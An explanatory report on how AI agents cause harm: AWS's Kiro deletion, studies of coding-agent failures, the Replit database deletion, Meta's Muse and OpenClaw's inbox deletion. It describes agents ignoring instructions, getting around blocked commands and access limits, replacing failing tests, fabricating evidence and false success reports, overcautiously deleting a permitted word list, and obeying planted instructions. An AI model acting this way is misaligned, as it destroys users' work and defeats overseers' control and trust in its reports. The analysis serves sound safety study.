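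The comparison with "any developer tool" is the weakest part of the defence. Unlike an ordinary tool, which deletes an environment when told to, an agent may delete one when asked to fix a problem. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, presented this difference as an advantage in December 2026, when he told customers that agents are flexible because "they're instructed with intentions and goals" (Kelly, 2026, *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines*).

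Amazon could fairly reply that software without AI also does things nobody intended, as its October outage showed. But engineers can read an ordinary script before they run it, and once they have fixed a bug they can expect it to stay fixed, whereas an agent might handle the same problem differently next time.

There is a much better case that the right control would have stopped either a person or an AI agent. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access to production without peer review, AI or not. If the system had required a second person's approval to delete the environment, Kiro's attempt to delete it would probably have done no harm.

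But permissions designed for people also rely on people's judgment. A company may let an engineer on night duty delete a production environment because an emergency might require it, and count on the engineer to hesitate, check the name of the system and perhaps wake a colleague. An agent that uses the engineer's credential gets the power to delete without the engineer's caution. Claude did advise Grigorev to keep his two websites apart, so LeadDev goes too far in writing that autonomous systems do not hesitate. But how reliably an agent hesitates depends on the model, so the AI is still part of the explanation.

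Peer review also tacitly relies on the two parties making relatively uncorrelated errors, but agents trained on similar data probably share blind spots (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, *AI Security Priorities*, 2026). If one proposed change in 100 is dangerous and a human reviewer misses a tenth of those, one dangerous change gets through for every 1,000 proposed. If the reviewer is another agent that misses six tenths of them because it shares the first agent's blind spots, six get through.

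Keeping a human reviewer avoids that problem, but people who must approve a constant stream of requests they didn't initiate start to approve them without reading. Developers are already lax about checking. TechTarget reports that in a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool, 96% did not trust AI code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

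Even if both premises were entirely true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. In the newspaper's account, the Cost Explorer outage required both a role that was too broad and an agent that chose to delete the environment. A narrower role would have stopped any agent from doing so, but that doesn't show whether this agent is prone to destructive actions.

Amazon is right about the more practical question of where to make the repair. A company can narrow a role's permissions within a day, but it can't do much about a model's judgement, particularly if it bought the model from someone else. People have to bear the responsibility in any case, since an agent can't pay compensation or lose its job.

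Calling this "user error", however, blames the person using the agent, even though other people set up the role. Amazon's leadership also set a target of 80% weekly use for Kiro and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget. Amazon sells Kiro too, and its customers have reason to care about the phrase, because it would put the blame on them if the agent deleted their environment.

Amazon added mandatory peer review, as a company would if it believed its access controls were at fault. This weakens a common objection to Amazon's account. *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), a blog post in the AI Incident Database, asks why the company needed system-wide safeguards if this was only user error.

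Amazon's later products are better evidence against the idea that an agent is just another developer tool. In December 2026, AWS previewed Greenlight, a service that checks mathematically whether an agent can break its owner's rules (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). It also previewed separate identities for individual agents (KBY Technologies, *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*). These products do, however, support the view that the fix belongs in access control.

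### Agents as insiders

Goel compares an agent with inherited credentials to an insider threat, meaning a person with a valid login who does harm from within. The comparison holds up to a point. Both are already past the defences that keep strangers out, and the damage either can do depends on their permissions. Kiro resembles a careless employee much more than a spy. The usual precautions for careless employees also apply to agents, such as removing unused permissions, requiring a second person's approval for drastic actions, and keeping logs.

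One difference between an agent and an employee is deterrence. An employee who deletes a live system may lose their job and reputation, and companies grant broad permissions partly because employees know that. Training can make a model cautious, but the company can't threaten it with dismissal.

Unusual behaviour is also harder to detect in a new agent. Monitoring software can flag an accountant who downloads the whole customer database at midnight because that accountant has never done so before, but an agent that started ten minutes ago has no past behaviour to compare against. Gekker and colleagues point out that existing access management systems are designed for people with stable roles and fairly predictable behaviour, whereas agents may exist only briefly and work across several organisations.

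Employees also make mistakes mostly independently of one another, while agents that share a model may not. Agents already work in large numbers. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that thousands of agents wrote every line of AWS Emulator, a program that imitates AWS on a developer's own computer.

An outsider who wants an employee to misuse their access has to bribe or deceive them, but with an agent it may be enough to leave text where the agent will read it. In Goel's experiment, the unprotected agent followed instructions planted in a file in nine runs out of ten, and with a content filter it still followed them in five.

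In some respects an agent is easier to manage than an employee. A company can test it many times on a copy of the system, record every tool call, and withdraw its permissions as soon as it finishes. Few employees would accept such controls. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving agents short-lived identities with permissions for one task instead of the user's full set. Several of these researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell security services for AI, but their advice follows directly from the principle of least privilege.

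Companies should be careful with the popular idea of treating an agent like a new hire who earns trust over time. A vendor update can change the model an agent runs on, so its past record may be a less reliable guide to its future behavior than an employee's would be.

### When nobody reviews the grant

At home, the user of a personal agent is also its administrator. If someone asks an agent to find a plumber's invoice, the agent needs to read one email, but the permission the user grants may well cover the entire mailbox, including the right to send and delete messages. That permission can also give the agent a way into the user's accounts with shops and other services, because they send password-reset links to the mailbox. A company might have an administrator who asks why an invoice search needs so much access. A private user gets a consent screen, usually while doing something else, and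 often has no realistic choice but to accept everything or give up on the task.

The user chooses which accounts to connect, but connecting a single mailbox can expose fifteen years of emails, including private information about everyone who wrote them.

The "user error" defence is much less convincing for consumer agents. An AWS administrator can rewrite a role, but a private user can't create a permission to read only the plumber's messages if neither the email company nor the agent's provider offers one. The user did click "accept", and a narrower permission would have prevented some of the harm, but those companies would be blaming the user for the absence of a control they could have supplied.

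Consumer agents can be confused deputies too. A teenager uses the kitchen tablet to ask a parent's agent to order headphones, and the shop accepts the order because it comes with the parent's login and saved card. Whoever ends up paying, the agent has used the parent's authority on behalf of someone who didn't have it. A company could fix this by having the agent act with the rights of the person asking, but the agent would have to identify that person, and the whole family uses the same login on the tablet.

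## How agents break systems in ordinary work

An agent's permissions determine how much damage it can do, but they don't explain why an agent asked to tidy a folder would empty it. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club lost customers' data without being attacked, and nobody at either organization intended the loss.

Both were operational failures, meaning harm an agent does during ordinary, well-meant work, with no attacker involved. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) studies such failures and defines them in nearly the same way, as unintended harm during benign, goal-directed use.

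An attacker can cause the same damage, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads. But blocking those instructions doesn't prevent the damage an agent does when it misunderstands its own user.

Operational failures also differ from ordinary bugs. If the online shop's agent writes a function that rounds postage incorrectly, a test fails, and a programmer corrects the function, the bug has harmed nobody. The agent causes an operational failure if it deletes the test to get rid of the error message, or tries to correct the postage by editing prices in the live database.

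The line is less clear in practice. Al Hasan and Biswas discarded bugs that had no operational impact, yet kept 41 cases of code that works but is insecure, which does no harm until someone puts it online and someone else attacks it. Some of their cases may be overreach, in which an agent knowingly goes beyond the scope its user set, but a user's complaint rarely contains enough information to tell.

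### Sorting 16,586 complaints

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and report problems, called issues. Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues from the official pages of 13 AI models and coding tools, including Claude Code. They used votes from three language models to filter out issues unrelated to safety, which left 789. Al Hasan and two trained annotators read those and confirmed 547 failures after removing setup errors, harmless bugs, and feature requests that users had presented as safety concerns.

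On trial sets of 30 and 39 issues, the annotators' labels agreed almost perfectly with the first author's (Cohen's kappa of 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 is complete agreement). The annotators therefore applied the labels consistently, but they couldn't check whether the complaints were accurate because they had only the users' accounts to go on.

The labels cover 33 types of risk, and one issue can have several. In 221 issues (40.4%), the agent broke an explicit instruction. It destroyed code, data or system files in 134 (24.5%) and got around an access restriction in 100 (18.3%). Researchers had paid little attention to these problems. Al Hasan and Biswas also reviewed 185 research papers and found only two mentions of the three most common types. They found ten mentions of copyright violation, which came up in only one issue.

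They then rated each failure on a five-point severity scale, adapted from one that security engineers use for software flaws:

| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 5, critical | Immediate harm that nobody can reverse, such as the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code |
| 4, high | Severe harm that takes a lot of manual work to repair, such as a version history the agent invented to hide its errors |
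| 3, medium | Silent damage, such as disabling security code so that a failing test no longer gets in the way |
| 2, low | Changes that make code harder to maintain, such as rewriting it for no good reason |
| 1, negligible | Trivial matters of style |

Of the 547 failures, 326 (almost 60%) were high or critical, with 176 at level 4 and 150 at level 5.

The scale mostly reflects the damage per person (d) and the unrecovered share (u) from the earlier formula for loss, and largely ignores the number of people affected (N). A hobbyist's permanent loss of 3,000 lines of code gets a 5, while a company's booking system failure that affects thousands of customers but is repaired over a weekend might get a 4. The 150 critical failures were therefore not all as large as the one at PocketOS.

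The consequences included system degradation in 411 issues (75.1%), meaning that something stopped working or worked worse. Data loss occurred in 170 (31.1%), a security breach in 101 (18.5%) and financial loss in 48. These categories also overlap.

More than 65% of the failures happened while the agent was fixing a bug or setting up and configuring software. Both tasks involve changing things and running commands until something works. Documentation accounted for only 46 issues, and making code run faster accounted for 18.

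Al Hasan and Biswas take this as a sign that the power to change a codebase makes failure much more likely. That's plausible, but the counts don't establish it, because programmers may ask for bug fixes far more often than for documentation. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge this in their limitations section.

The evidence on severity is better. The damage was high or critical in 65.1% of bug fixes that went wrong and 68.4% of setup and configuration failures, compared with under half of failures in documentation and in optimisation. This comparison doesn't depend on how common each task is, though 18 optimisation failures are too few to support a firm conclusion about that category.

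### Deleted, overwritten and leaked files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues looked more narrowly at how coding agents misuse the files on their users' computers. They gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, 205 of them from GitHub and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. They left out cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

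Of the 290 reports, 158 were incidents with confirmed harm. There were also 49 exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack the agent, and 83 weaknesses, which were flaws not shown to have harmed anyone. Only the incidents can be operational failures, but the figures on harm cover all 207 incidents and exploits, so they include some attacks.

Overwriting was the most common kind of harm, at 44%, followed by deletion at 39% and leaked secrets at 17%. News stories are nearly always about deletion, but overwriting can be worse in one way, because the file keeps its name and its place in the folder, and the owner may not notice the damage until they open it. The agent may have replaced the contents with a short stub or emptied the file. In one report, an agent that needed to store a single setting overwrote a credentials file with just that setting and lost all the others.

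The harm extended beyond the project folder in 42% of cases. Where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to undo. The easy repairs typically took one command in Git, the program most developers use to keep old versions of their code. Git can restore only work that the developer has saved as a version, or "committed". One agent ran two Git cleanup commands without being asked and deleted 11.5 hours of work that the user hadn't yet committed.

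Zhong and colleagues then sorted the causes by source. The model was a cause in 168 of the 290 reports, the harness in 218 and the user in 105, and many reports had more than one of these causes. The 218 includes many complaints about the harness itself, such as a sandbox that blocks a test program or an approval button that doesn't work, and in many of those cases nobody lost anything. The harness also counts as a cause when it fails to stop a bad command from the model. Its higher count therefore doesn't show that harnesses do more damage than models.

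Al Hasan and Biswas examined a sample of 15 failures and attributed nine to the model and six to the software around it. They call this finding preliminary, and the sample is too small to be conclusive.

### From a reasonable request to a destructive command

Zhong and colleagues found 130 reports in which the model's action didn't match what the user wanted. In 76 of them, the model pursued the wrong goal. One user asked Claude Code to reorganise a folder and archive any files that didn't fit a category. The agent deleted them instead, including years of teaching materials. Archiving and deleting both leave the folder tidy, so an agent with that goal could do either.

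Some failures happen when an agent treats passing tests as the goal. In one report, an agent in Cursor replaced a failing test with one that always passes, then said that the tests had passed. Al Hasan and Biswas call this "reward exploitation" and list it as a factor in 122 of the 547 failures they studied. In one of their examples, an agent that was supposed to fix mismatched data types got rid of the errors by disabling the code that produced them.

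In 50 reports the model understood the task but got its scope wrong. A user asked GitHub's Copilot to delete the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. An agent needs a reliable record of which files it created to carry out that request correctly. Grigorev gave his agent a similar task, removing only the duplicates, but its record was outdated.

Another 27 reports involved malformed commands or other incorrect use of a tool. In one, an agent tried to delete an item named "~". On Mac and Linux computers, that character in a command stands for the user's home directory, the folder that holds their documents, photos and settings, unless the command marks it as literal text. The agent didn't mark it, so the command deleted the home directory. The agent had the right goal and scope, and a backslash or a pair of quotation marks would have prevented the loss. In another report,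 a command with faulty quotation marks wiped more than 350 GB from a drive, even though the user had turned on two settings meant to protect against deletion.

A correctly written command can be just as destructive if the agent is wrong about what is on the disk. Apple's iCloud can keep a file online and leave only an empty placeholder on the computer. One agent copied some of these placeholders, treated the copies as a backup, and deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents.

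A developer described a larger accident of this kind in September 2026, in a Reddit post that has since disappeared. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) has more detail. The developer was working on software for analysing the history of stock options and had told the agent to make its corrections on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven tasks went well. For the last, the agent had to rebuild a test copy that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere. While deleting the old copy, the agent followed the junctions and deleted the real files. It also destroyed the stored versions from which Git could have restored them. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files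 due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the same cause. These reports all rely on one person's account, but the mechanism is credible, and a hastily written script could easily do the same.

Newer models still make such mistakes. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. The agent replied, "Sorry, typo". Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how another developer lost a 700 GB home directory that same month while testing safeguards against deletion. The cause was a variable collision, in which two parts of a program use one name for different things. Shortly before, the harness had automatically switched to an older model, Opus 4.8, and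 the switch may have contributed.

### Instructions the agent ignores or no longer has

Users often try to prevent accidents by writing rules in the conversation or in a file that the harness adds to every prompt. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which the model didn't follow such rules.

In 38 of them, the agent had the rule and ignored it. One project's rules file explicitly prohibited a Git command that discards work the developer has set aside for later. Claude Code ran the command anyway and permanently deleted three days of work. It then said that it concentrates on the problem and skips checking the rules. As with the agent at PocketOS, this explanation isn't good evidence of what happened inside the model.

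Al Hasan and Biswas rely on similar admissions when they discuss causes. The contributing factor they found most often, in 244 failures (44.6%), is "instruction prioritization failure". They explain that the model's attention favours rewriting the code in front of it, so it neglects prohibitions such as "do not modify the database". That may be right, but they worked only from users' complaints and couldn't observe the models' internals. For now, the label mainly means that the agent had an instruction and didn't follow it.

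In 28 reports, the rule was no longer in the text the model was working from. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a session gets too long, the harness replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits a rule, the model continues without it. One user had restricted what Claude Code could do with Git. After a compaction, the agent copied changes from the wrong branches and rewrote the project's history without permission.

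The difference affects which fixes can work. A better model might stop ignoring rules, but as Zhong and colleagues point out, no model can obey a rule that isn't in its prompt. Longer prompts may help. Al Hasan and Biswas counted 22 cases of what they call "contextual forgetting" in September 2025 and only seven in December, possibly because models that can take in more text had become more common. They couldn't confirm this because users rarely say which model version they used.

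Outdated information can be as harmful as missing information. One agent read an eight-day-old project document, concluded that the login system was broken, and proposed deleting working production code to rebuild it. Nothing was lost, but the agent wrote afterwards that it would have gone ahead confidently.

Al Hasan and Biswas list "security criticality blindness" as a factor in 141 failures. The term means that the agent handled a file of passwords with no more care than any other file. In one example, a user asked an agent to find out why part of a web service was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the user's computer for credentials, found some in a settings file, and put them into a command that sent them to an outside service, which recorded them in its logs. An agent at PocketOS also used a credential it happened to find to get past an obstacle.

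Excessive caution can also cause damage, though this is rare, with 15 cases. In one, a developer was building a filter to block offensive usernames, which requires a list of offensive words. The agent treated the list as a violation of its content policy and deleted it, even though the developer had selected "no" when it asked.

### Why nobody stopped the command

A harness could catch many of these mistakes before they do damage, since every tool call passes through it. Zhong and colleagues found that a protective measure in the harness had failed in 147 of the 290 reports, and 77 of these failures involved shell commands. For example, a harness may block its file-reading tool from opening a password file but let the agent print the same file with a shell command.

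Some harnesses check the wording of shell commands, but an agent can delete a file in many ways. When one version of Codex blocked the usual command, the agent deleted files with a short Python program. This doesn't require malice. An agent trying to finish a task may treat a blocked command like any other error and look for another way.

Strict settings can also cause trouble, because users turn them off when they get in the way. A Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

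In 105 reports, the user contributed to the failure. In 80 of these, the agent's actions went through automatically, often because the user had switched to "YOLO mode", in which the harness stops asking for approval. Otherwise, they may have to answer hundreds of requests in one session. In 31 reports, the request for approval left out information the user needed. For example, a bug in Codex caused it to display only the first command in a chain, so anyone who clicked "yes" also approved commands they hadn't seen. In another case, Claude Code showed the user every request to delete configuration files, and the user approved each one without reading it.

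It seems harsh to blame the user for this. A person who approves a command named "setup" can't know what the script behind it will do without reading it, and reading every script would remove most of the benefit of having an agent.

### The Replit deletion

A July 2025 incident on the app-building service Replit involved several of these mechanisms. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing Replit's agent and posting about it during the test. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, but the agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

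Lemkin asked the agent what had happened, and it answered that it had run commands without authorisation and had "panicked" when its queries returned empty results. It also told him, wrongly, that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the database, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself, but he couldn't tell whether the agent had made up the claim about the rollback or didn't know about the recovery options.

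The agent also fabricated data to cover up its error, according to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*. This claim calls for some caution because an AI wrote the OECD summary, which also describes the data loss as permanent even though Lemkin recovered the data.

The freeze seems to have been mainly an instruction to the agent. If the database had blocked all changes during the freeze, the agent couldn't have deleted it, however it interpreted Lemkin's orders. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted data from production, which "should never be possible". The company then separated development databases from production databases automatically, improved its rollback system, and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change anything. Only the planning mode came from the complaint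 about the freeze. Separating the databases would have helped even without a freeze.

### Why a false report of success makes damage worse

If Lemkin had believed the agent about the rollback, he might have given up on data he could still recover. The deletion would have been the same, but the unrecovered share of the damage, u in the formula for loss, would have risen from almost zero to one.

False reports are common in both studies. Al Hasan and Biswas divide them into three types. In 86 failures, which they label deception, the agent claimed without evidence to have done or checked something. In 53 it also produced fake evidence, such as an invented test log, and in 50 it presented flawed or untested work as reliable. They use "deception" to describe what the agent wrote and do not claim that it intended to mislead anyone.

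Zhong and colleagues found that, where the reports showed how an agent reacted after doing harm, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21% recognised the harm and apologised, and 11% gave a false account of what had happened. One agent claimed to have fixed 15 out of 15 bugs when it had made up data and left the document worse than before.

Many of the cases in the 68% probably occur because the agent sees no sign of the damage. The standard Linux command for deleting files prints nothing when it succeeds, whether it has removed one file or a hundred thousand. The model treats the empty result as success and continues. In one report, Copilot erased the contents of a file and stated that there had been no problems. Even a model that is always honest would produce false reports, because it can't report damage it has no information about.

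A false report of success has much the same effect on the user whether the agent didn't know about the problem or made the report up. The user stops checking, and the chance to undo the damage may run out. Suppose a company keeps nightly backups of its database for 14 days, and an agent corrupts a table on the first of the month. If someone notices on the third, the company can restore a clean copy and lose only two days of changes. If no one notices until the twentieth, every remaining backup contains the corrupted table.

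People also rely on what an agent tells them about its own work, and a false report can send them looking for a fault in the wrong place. In September 2025, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web service and told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code". The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent said it had restored the file and that a comparison showed no differences, but the changes were still there. It had also added a software library without checking that the hosting service could run it, which crashed the production system and forced an emergency rollback. The developer spent hours debugging.

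The developer in the September 2026 case, by contrast, got a message to stop and read because the agent had broken something. The message couldn't restore the 48,218 files, but it meant he didn't have to discover the damage piece by piece.

An agent can appear to succeed and delete nothing, yet still run up a large bill. A developer asked Claude Code to set up a database on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for a development project with only 35 megabytes of data. The agent didn't check the size of the data, the prices or what the developer already had. It chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, added duplicates of other services, and didn't warn the developer about the cost. Everything worked, so the developer had no reason to investigate until six months later, when a $2,400 bill arrived for a setup that should have cost about $30.

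The waste came to roughly $395 a month, so checking the costs after the first month would have prevented five-sixths of it. Al Hasan and Biswas rate this case as critical, the level they define as immediate and irreversible harm. The loss was irreversible, but it built up gradually. A scale designed around sudden destruction doesn't fit a loss that grows until somebody notices it. For such losses, the delay in discovery matters more than anything the agent did on the first day.

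### What public complaints leave out

Neither study can show how often agents fail, because neither counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The 547 failures are 3.3% of the issues that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, but that is a share of complaints and doesn't measure the risk of using an agent.

The share of severe cases is also unreliable, because people are more likely to report a disaster than a nuisance. Suppose agents cause 1,000 minor failures and 30 severe ones, and users report 1% of the minor failures and half of the severe ones. A researcher would find 10 minor reports and 15 severe ones, so 60% of the sample would be severe, although the true share is about 3%. These numbers are made up, but they show that a sample can be "almost 60% high or critical" even when nearly all failures are minor. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge this bias, and their filtering only partly reduces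 it.

Silent failures are also missing, because users can't report harm they haven't noticed, such as damage to a file they haven't reopened. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The last group appears in the data only because security researchers reported those cases. The 83% figure is therefore weak evidence of how quickly people notice harm in general.

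Comparisons between products are also risky. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 reports and is also common among the 547 failures. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute this to its popularity and its busy public issue page. The studies aren't fully independent, because both draw on that page over overlapping periods and may have counted some of the same complaints. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate samples.

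The main limitation in comparing company agents with home agents is where the failures happened. Zhong and colleagues studied agents that run on the user's own machine, and many of the losses were of home directories, personal photos and unfinished code. Al Hasan and Biswas say that public GitHub pages probably underrepresent company deployments and incidents that companies handle internally. Some production systems do appear, such as the web service that crashed in September 2025. But the best-known production cases became public one at a time. For example, *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) brought the DataTalks.Club deletion to a wider audience.

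These accidents very likely have the same causes in companies, which run the same models and harnesses. An agent can misread a scope or lose track of a rule as easily on a server as on a laptop. The share of accidents that can be reversed may differ, though. Users in the file study could repair 60% of theirs, at least in principle, and a well-run company may be able to reverse more because it has separate backups and a second person who reviews changes. But an accident that would take up a lone developer's afternoon could leave thousands of a company's customers without a service.

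## How consumer-facing agents cause harm

Personal agents can misread a request or lose track of a rule just as coding agents do, but they work in different conditions. Most of their users have never had to decide what a program may do with a credential. Much of what the agents read comes from strangers, since anyone can send an email or answer an advertisement. Many of their actions also affect others, such as buyers, friends or shops, who never agreed to deal with an agent.

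The harm may fall on the user or on one of those other people, and it may start with a mistake or with an outsider who manipulates the agent. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026), cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he doesn't trust personal agents with his email or bank details because they "could be taken advantage of" or could exceed their instructions. The best-known consumer case so far involved no outside manipulation.

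### The Muse pickup

In late September 2026, a few days after Meta launched Muse, the consumer technology reviewer Matt Robb tried using it to sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace so that he wouldn't have to haggle. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that within a day, Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb wasn't there and didn't know that anyone was coming.

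The buyer waited outside for about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Muse told Robb about the visit only afterwards, and he instructed it not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him. He also complained that it had accepted a "lowball price", as TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports. He and the buyer later made amends.

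Muse also seems to have made a mistake with another item, suggesting to a potential buyer that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum. Meta acknowledged that one as the agent's error but didn't comment further.

### Did Robb give permission?

Meta's first public response came from David Singleton, an executive at its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He said he had contacted Robb to investigate, and that in similar reports Meta had consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that those findings didn't settle Robb's case. Robb's screenshots didn't settle it either, because they showed what Muse had done but not what he had allowed it to do.

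Meta's review then found "no breach of privacy controls", according to EconoTimes. Robb had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, so Muse could reply without asking each time. He had also given it his building's address as the pickup location, and the permission covered a reply template containing it. Robb doesn't dispute any of this, but he had expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer or inviting someone to his home. He says Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

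Muse therefore technically had permission to give out the address, contrary to early reports. But Robb had approved a tool, and he thought he was approving a kind of decision. Telling a buyer that the keyboard is still available and telling the buyer to come over tonight both take one Marketplace message, and once a user has permanently approved the tool, the harness allows both. Crane's token at PocketOS likewise allowed more than he realised.

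When Meta launched Muse in the UK in November, it said that each purchase needs separate approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Muse therefore has to ask before it spends $20 of a user's money, but with a setting like Robb's it could tell a stranger where the user lives without asking. Unlike a purchase, which can be refunded, that disclosure can't be undone.

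The message "Yep, I'm here!" is a separate problem because no permission could have made it true. It resembles a coding agent's false report that all tests have passed, except that it misled someone other than the user. The buyer had little reason to doubt it because it came from the seller's own account. Meta's finding about privacy controls doesn't address this part of the complaint.

Robb lost some privacy and the buyer lost an evening, so the damage was small. It could easily have been worse, and Robb mentioned that a stranger could turn up at the home of someone more vulnerable.

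### The deleted inbox

OpenClaw is a free personal agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, files and cryptocurrency wallets. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it attracted millions of users within weeks of going viral in late January 2026. One user was Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend.

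The agent had worked well for weeks on Yue's small test inbox. In February she connected her real inbox, asked for suggestions about what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly's *openclaw ai agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for meta director* (2026).

The programmer Simon Willison reproduced Yue's posts and screenshots on his blog (Willison, 2026). They show that Yue asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of which contained a comment with a plan to keep going until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on.

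Her explanation, which Willison also quotes, is that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the harness lost the instruction to wait when it summarised the earlier text. Zhong and colleagues found the same kind of loss among coding agents, so her explanation is credible, but it remains her own diagnosis. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed something.

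A lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent kept deleting after 6:01, because Yue had sent new instructions by then. Perhaps the harness held her messages back until the agent had finished its run. If so, she had no working way to stop the agent, even though she was watching and reacted within a minute or two.

The weeks of testing gave Yue false confidence. A small inbox doesn't fill the model's prompt, so the condition that caused the failure probably never arose in the test. Software engineers know this problem from test copies that hold a hundred records instead of a million. A user who has never heard of compaction has no reason to expect an agent to follow an instruction in a small mailbox but lose it in a big one. Yue didn't foresee this either, although she knew far more about AI than almost any consumer.

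How much she lost for good is less certain. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts the number at "hundreds", whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. At least one of the commands in the screenshots was meant to move messages to the trash. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover many of them.

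### People who never agreed to deal with an agent

Yue's agent mostly harmed Yue, who had installed it. But a mailbox also contains other people's private information. Veronica Rivera, who researches security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads what friends and family have sent, even if those people never explicitly agreed to that.

Suppose a woman emails her brother about a medical diagnosis. A month later, his agent arranges a family dinner and tells a cousin that the woman may be too ill to come. There was no attack, and the agent may even have been trying to be considerate. The woman never agreed to let the agent read her email, so she has no permission to withdraw. Her brother can disconnect the mailbox, but Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto points out that this doesn't undo what an agent has already seen.

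Sometimes a user and a company disagree about whether the user consented. Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, reported that Muse was monitoring the notifications on his Mac, including private messages, and that he hadn't given it that access. A Meta spokesperson replied that a user must first turn on two settings, but Aten says he turned on neither. Apple announced in October that it would introduce new controls on what agents can read on a Mac, but it didn't name any product.

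Businesses may object too, as Amazon did in September when it blocked Meta's Muse from shopping on its site. *Amazon Blocks Meta’s Muse AI Assistant* (Gruber, 2026) quotes GeekWire's report of Amazon's complaints: Meta hadn't told Amazon that Muse would use the store, the agent didn't identify itself, and it appeared to store customers' login details. Gruber is torn because he thinks it normal for a shop to block unauthorised software but notes that Amazon couldn't stop a human assistant from buying things for an employer.

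The comparison with a human assistant is a good argument for the customer's right to delegate shopping, but it doesn't answer the complaint about passwords. A human assistant knows one household's login, while a company that stores logins for all its users gives a thief one place to steal many accounts. Amazon isn't a disinterested critic, however, since it has its own shopping assistant.

### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

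Someone who asks an agent to reorder printer ink might receive $60 worth of cartridges for a different printer. The shop has delivered what the agent ordered, and the bank sees a valid payment. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares the agent to a person who has borrowed a credit card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still treats the payment as authorised, and the cardholder is liable.

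According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only card provider that currently protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. Customers of other providers depend mainly on the shop's return policy. The article relies heavily on Aaron Painter, whose company, Nametag, sells identity checks and would benefit if agents had to verify their users more often. His description of how banks see these payments today is plausible, but it doesn't establish how a court would decide a dispute.

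The printer ink is also an easy case, because the user did want the agent to buy ink. Two other cases are harder:

- The user sets a limit of $60 and the agent spends $600. The user authorised a purchase, but not this one.
- A web page tricks the agent into buying gift cards for a thief. The user authorised the agent and the thief never touched the card, but the user certainly didn't want to buy the gift cards.

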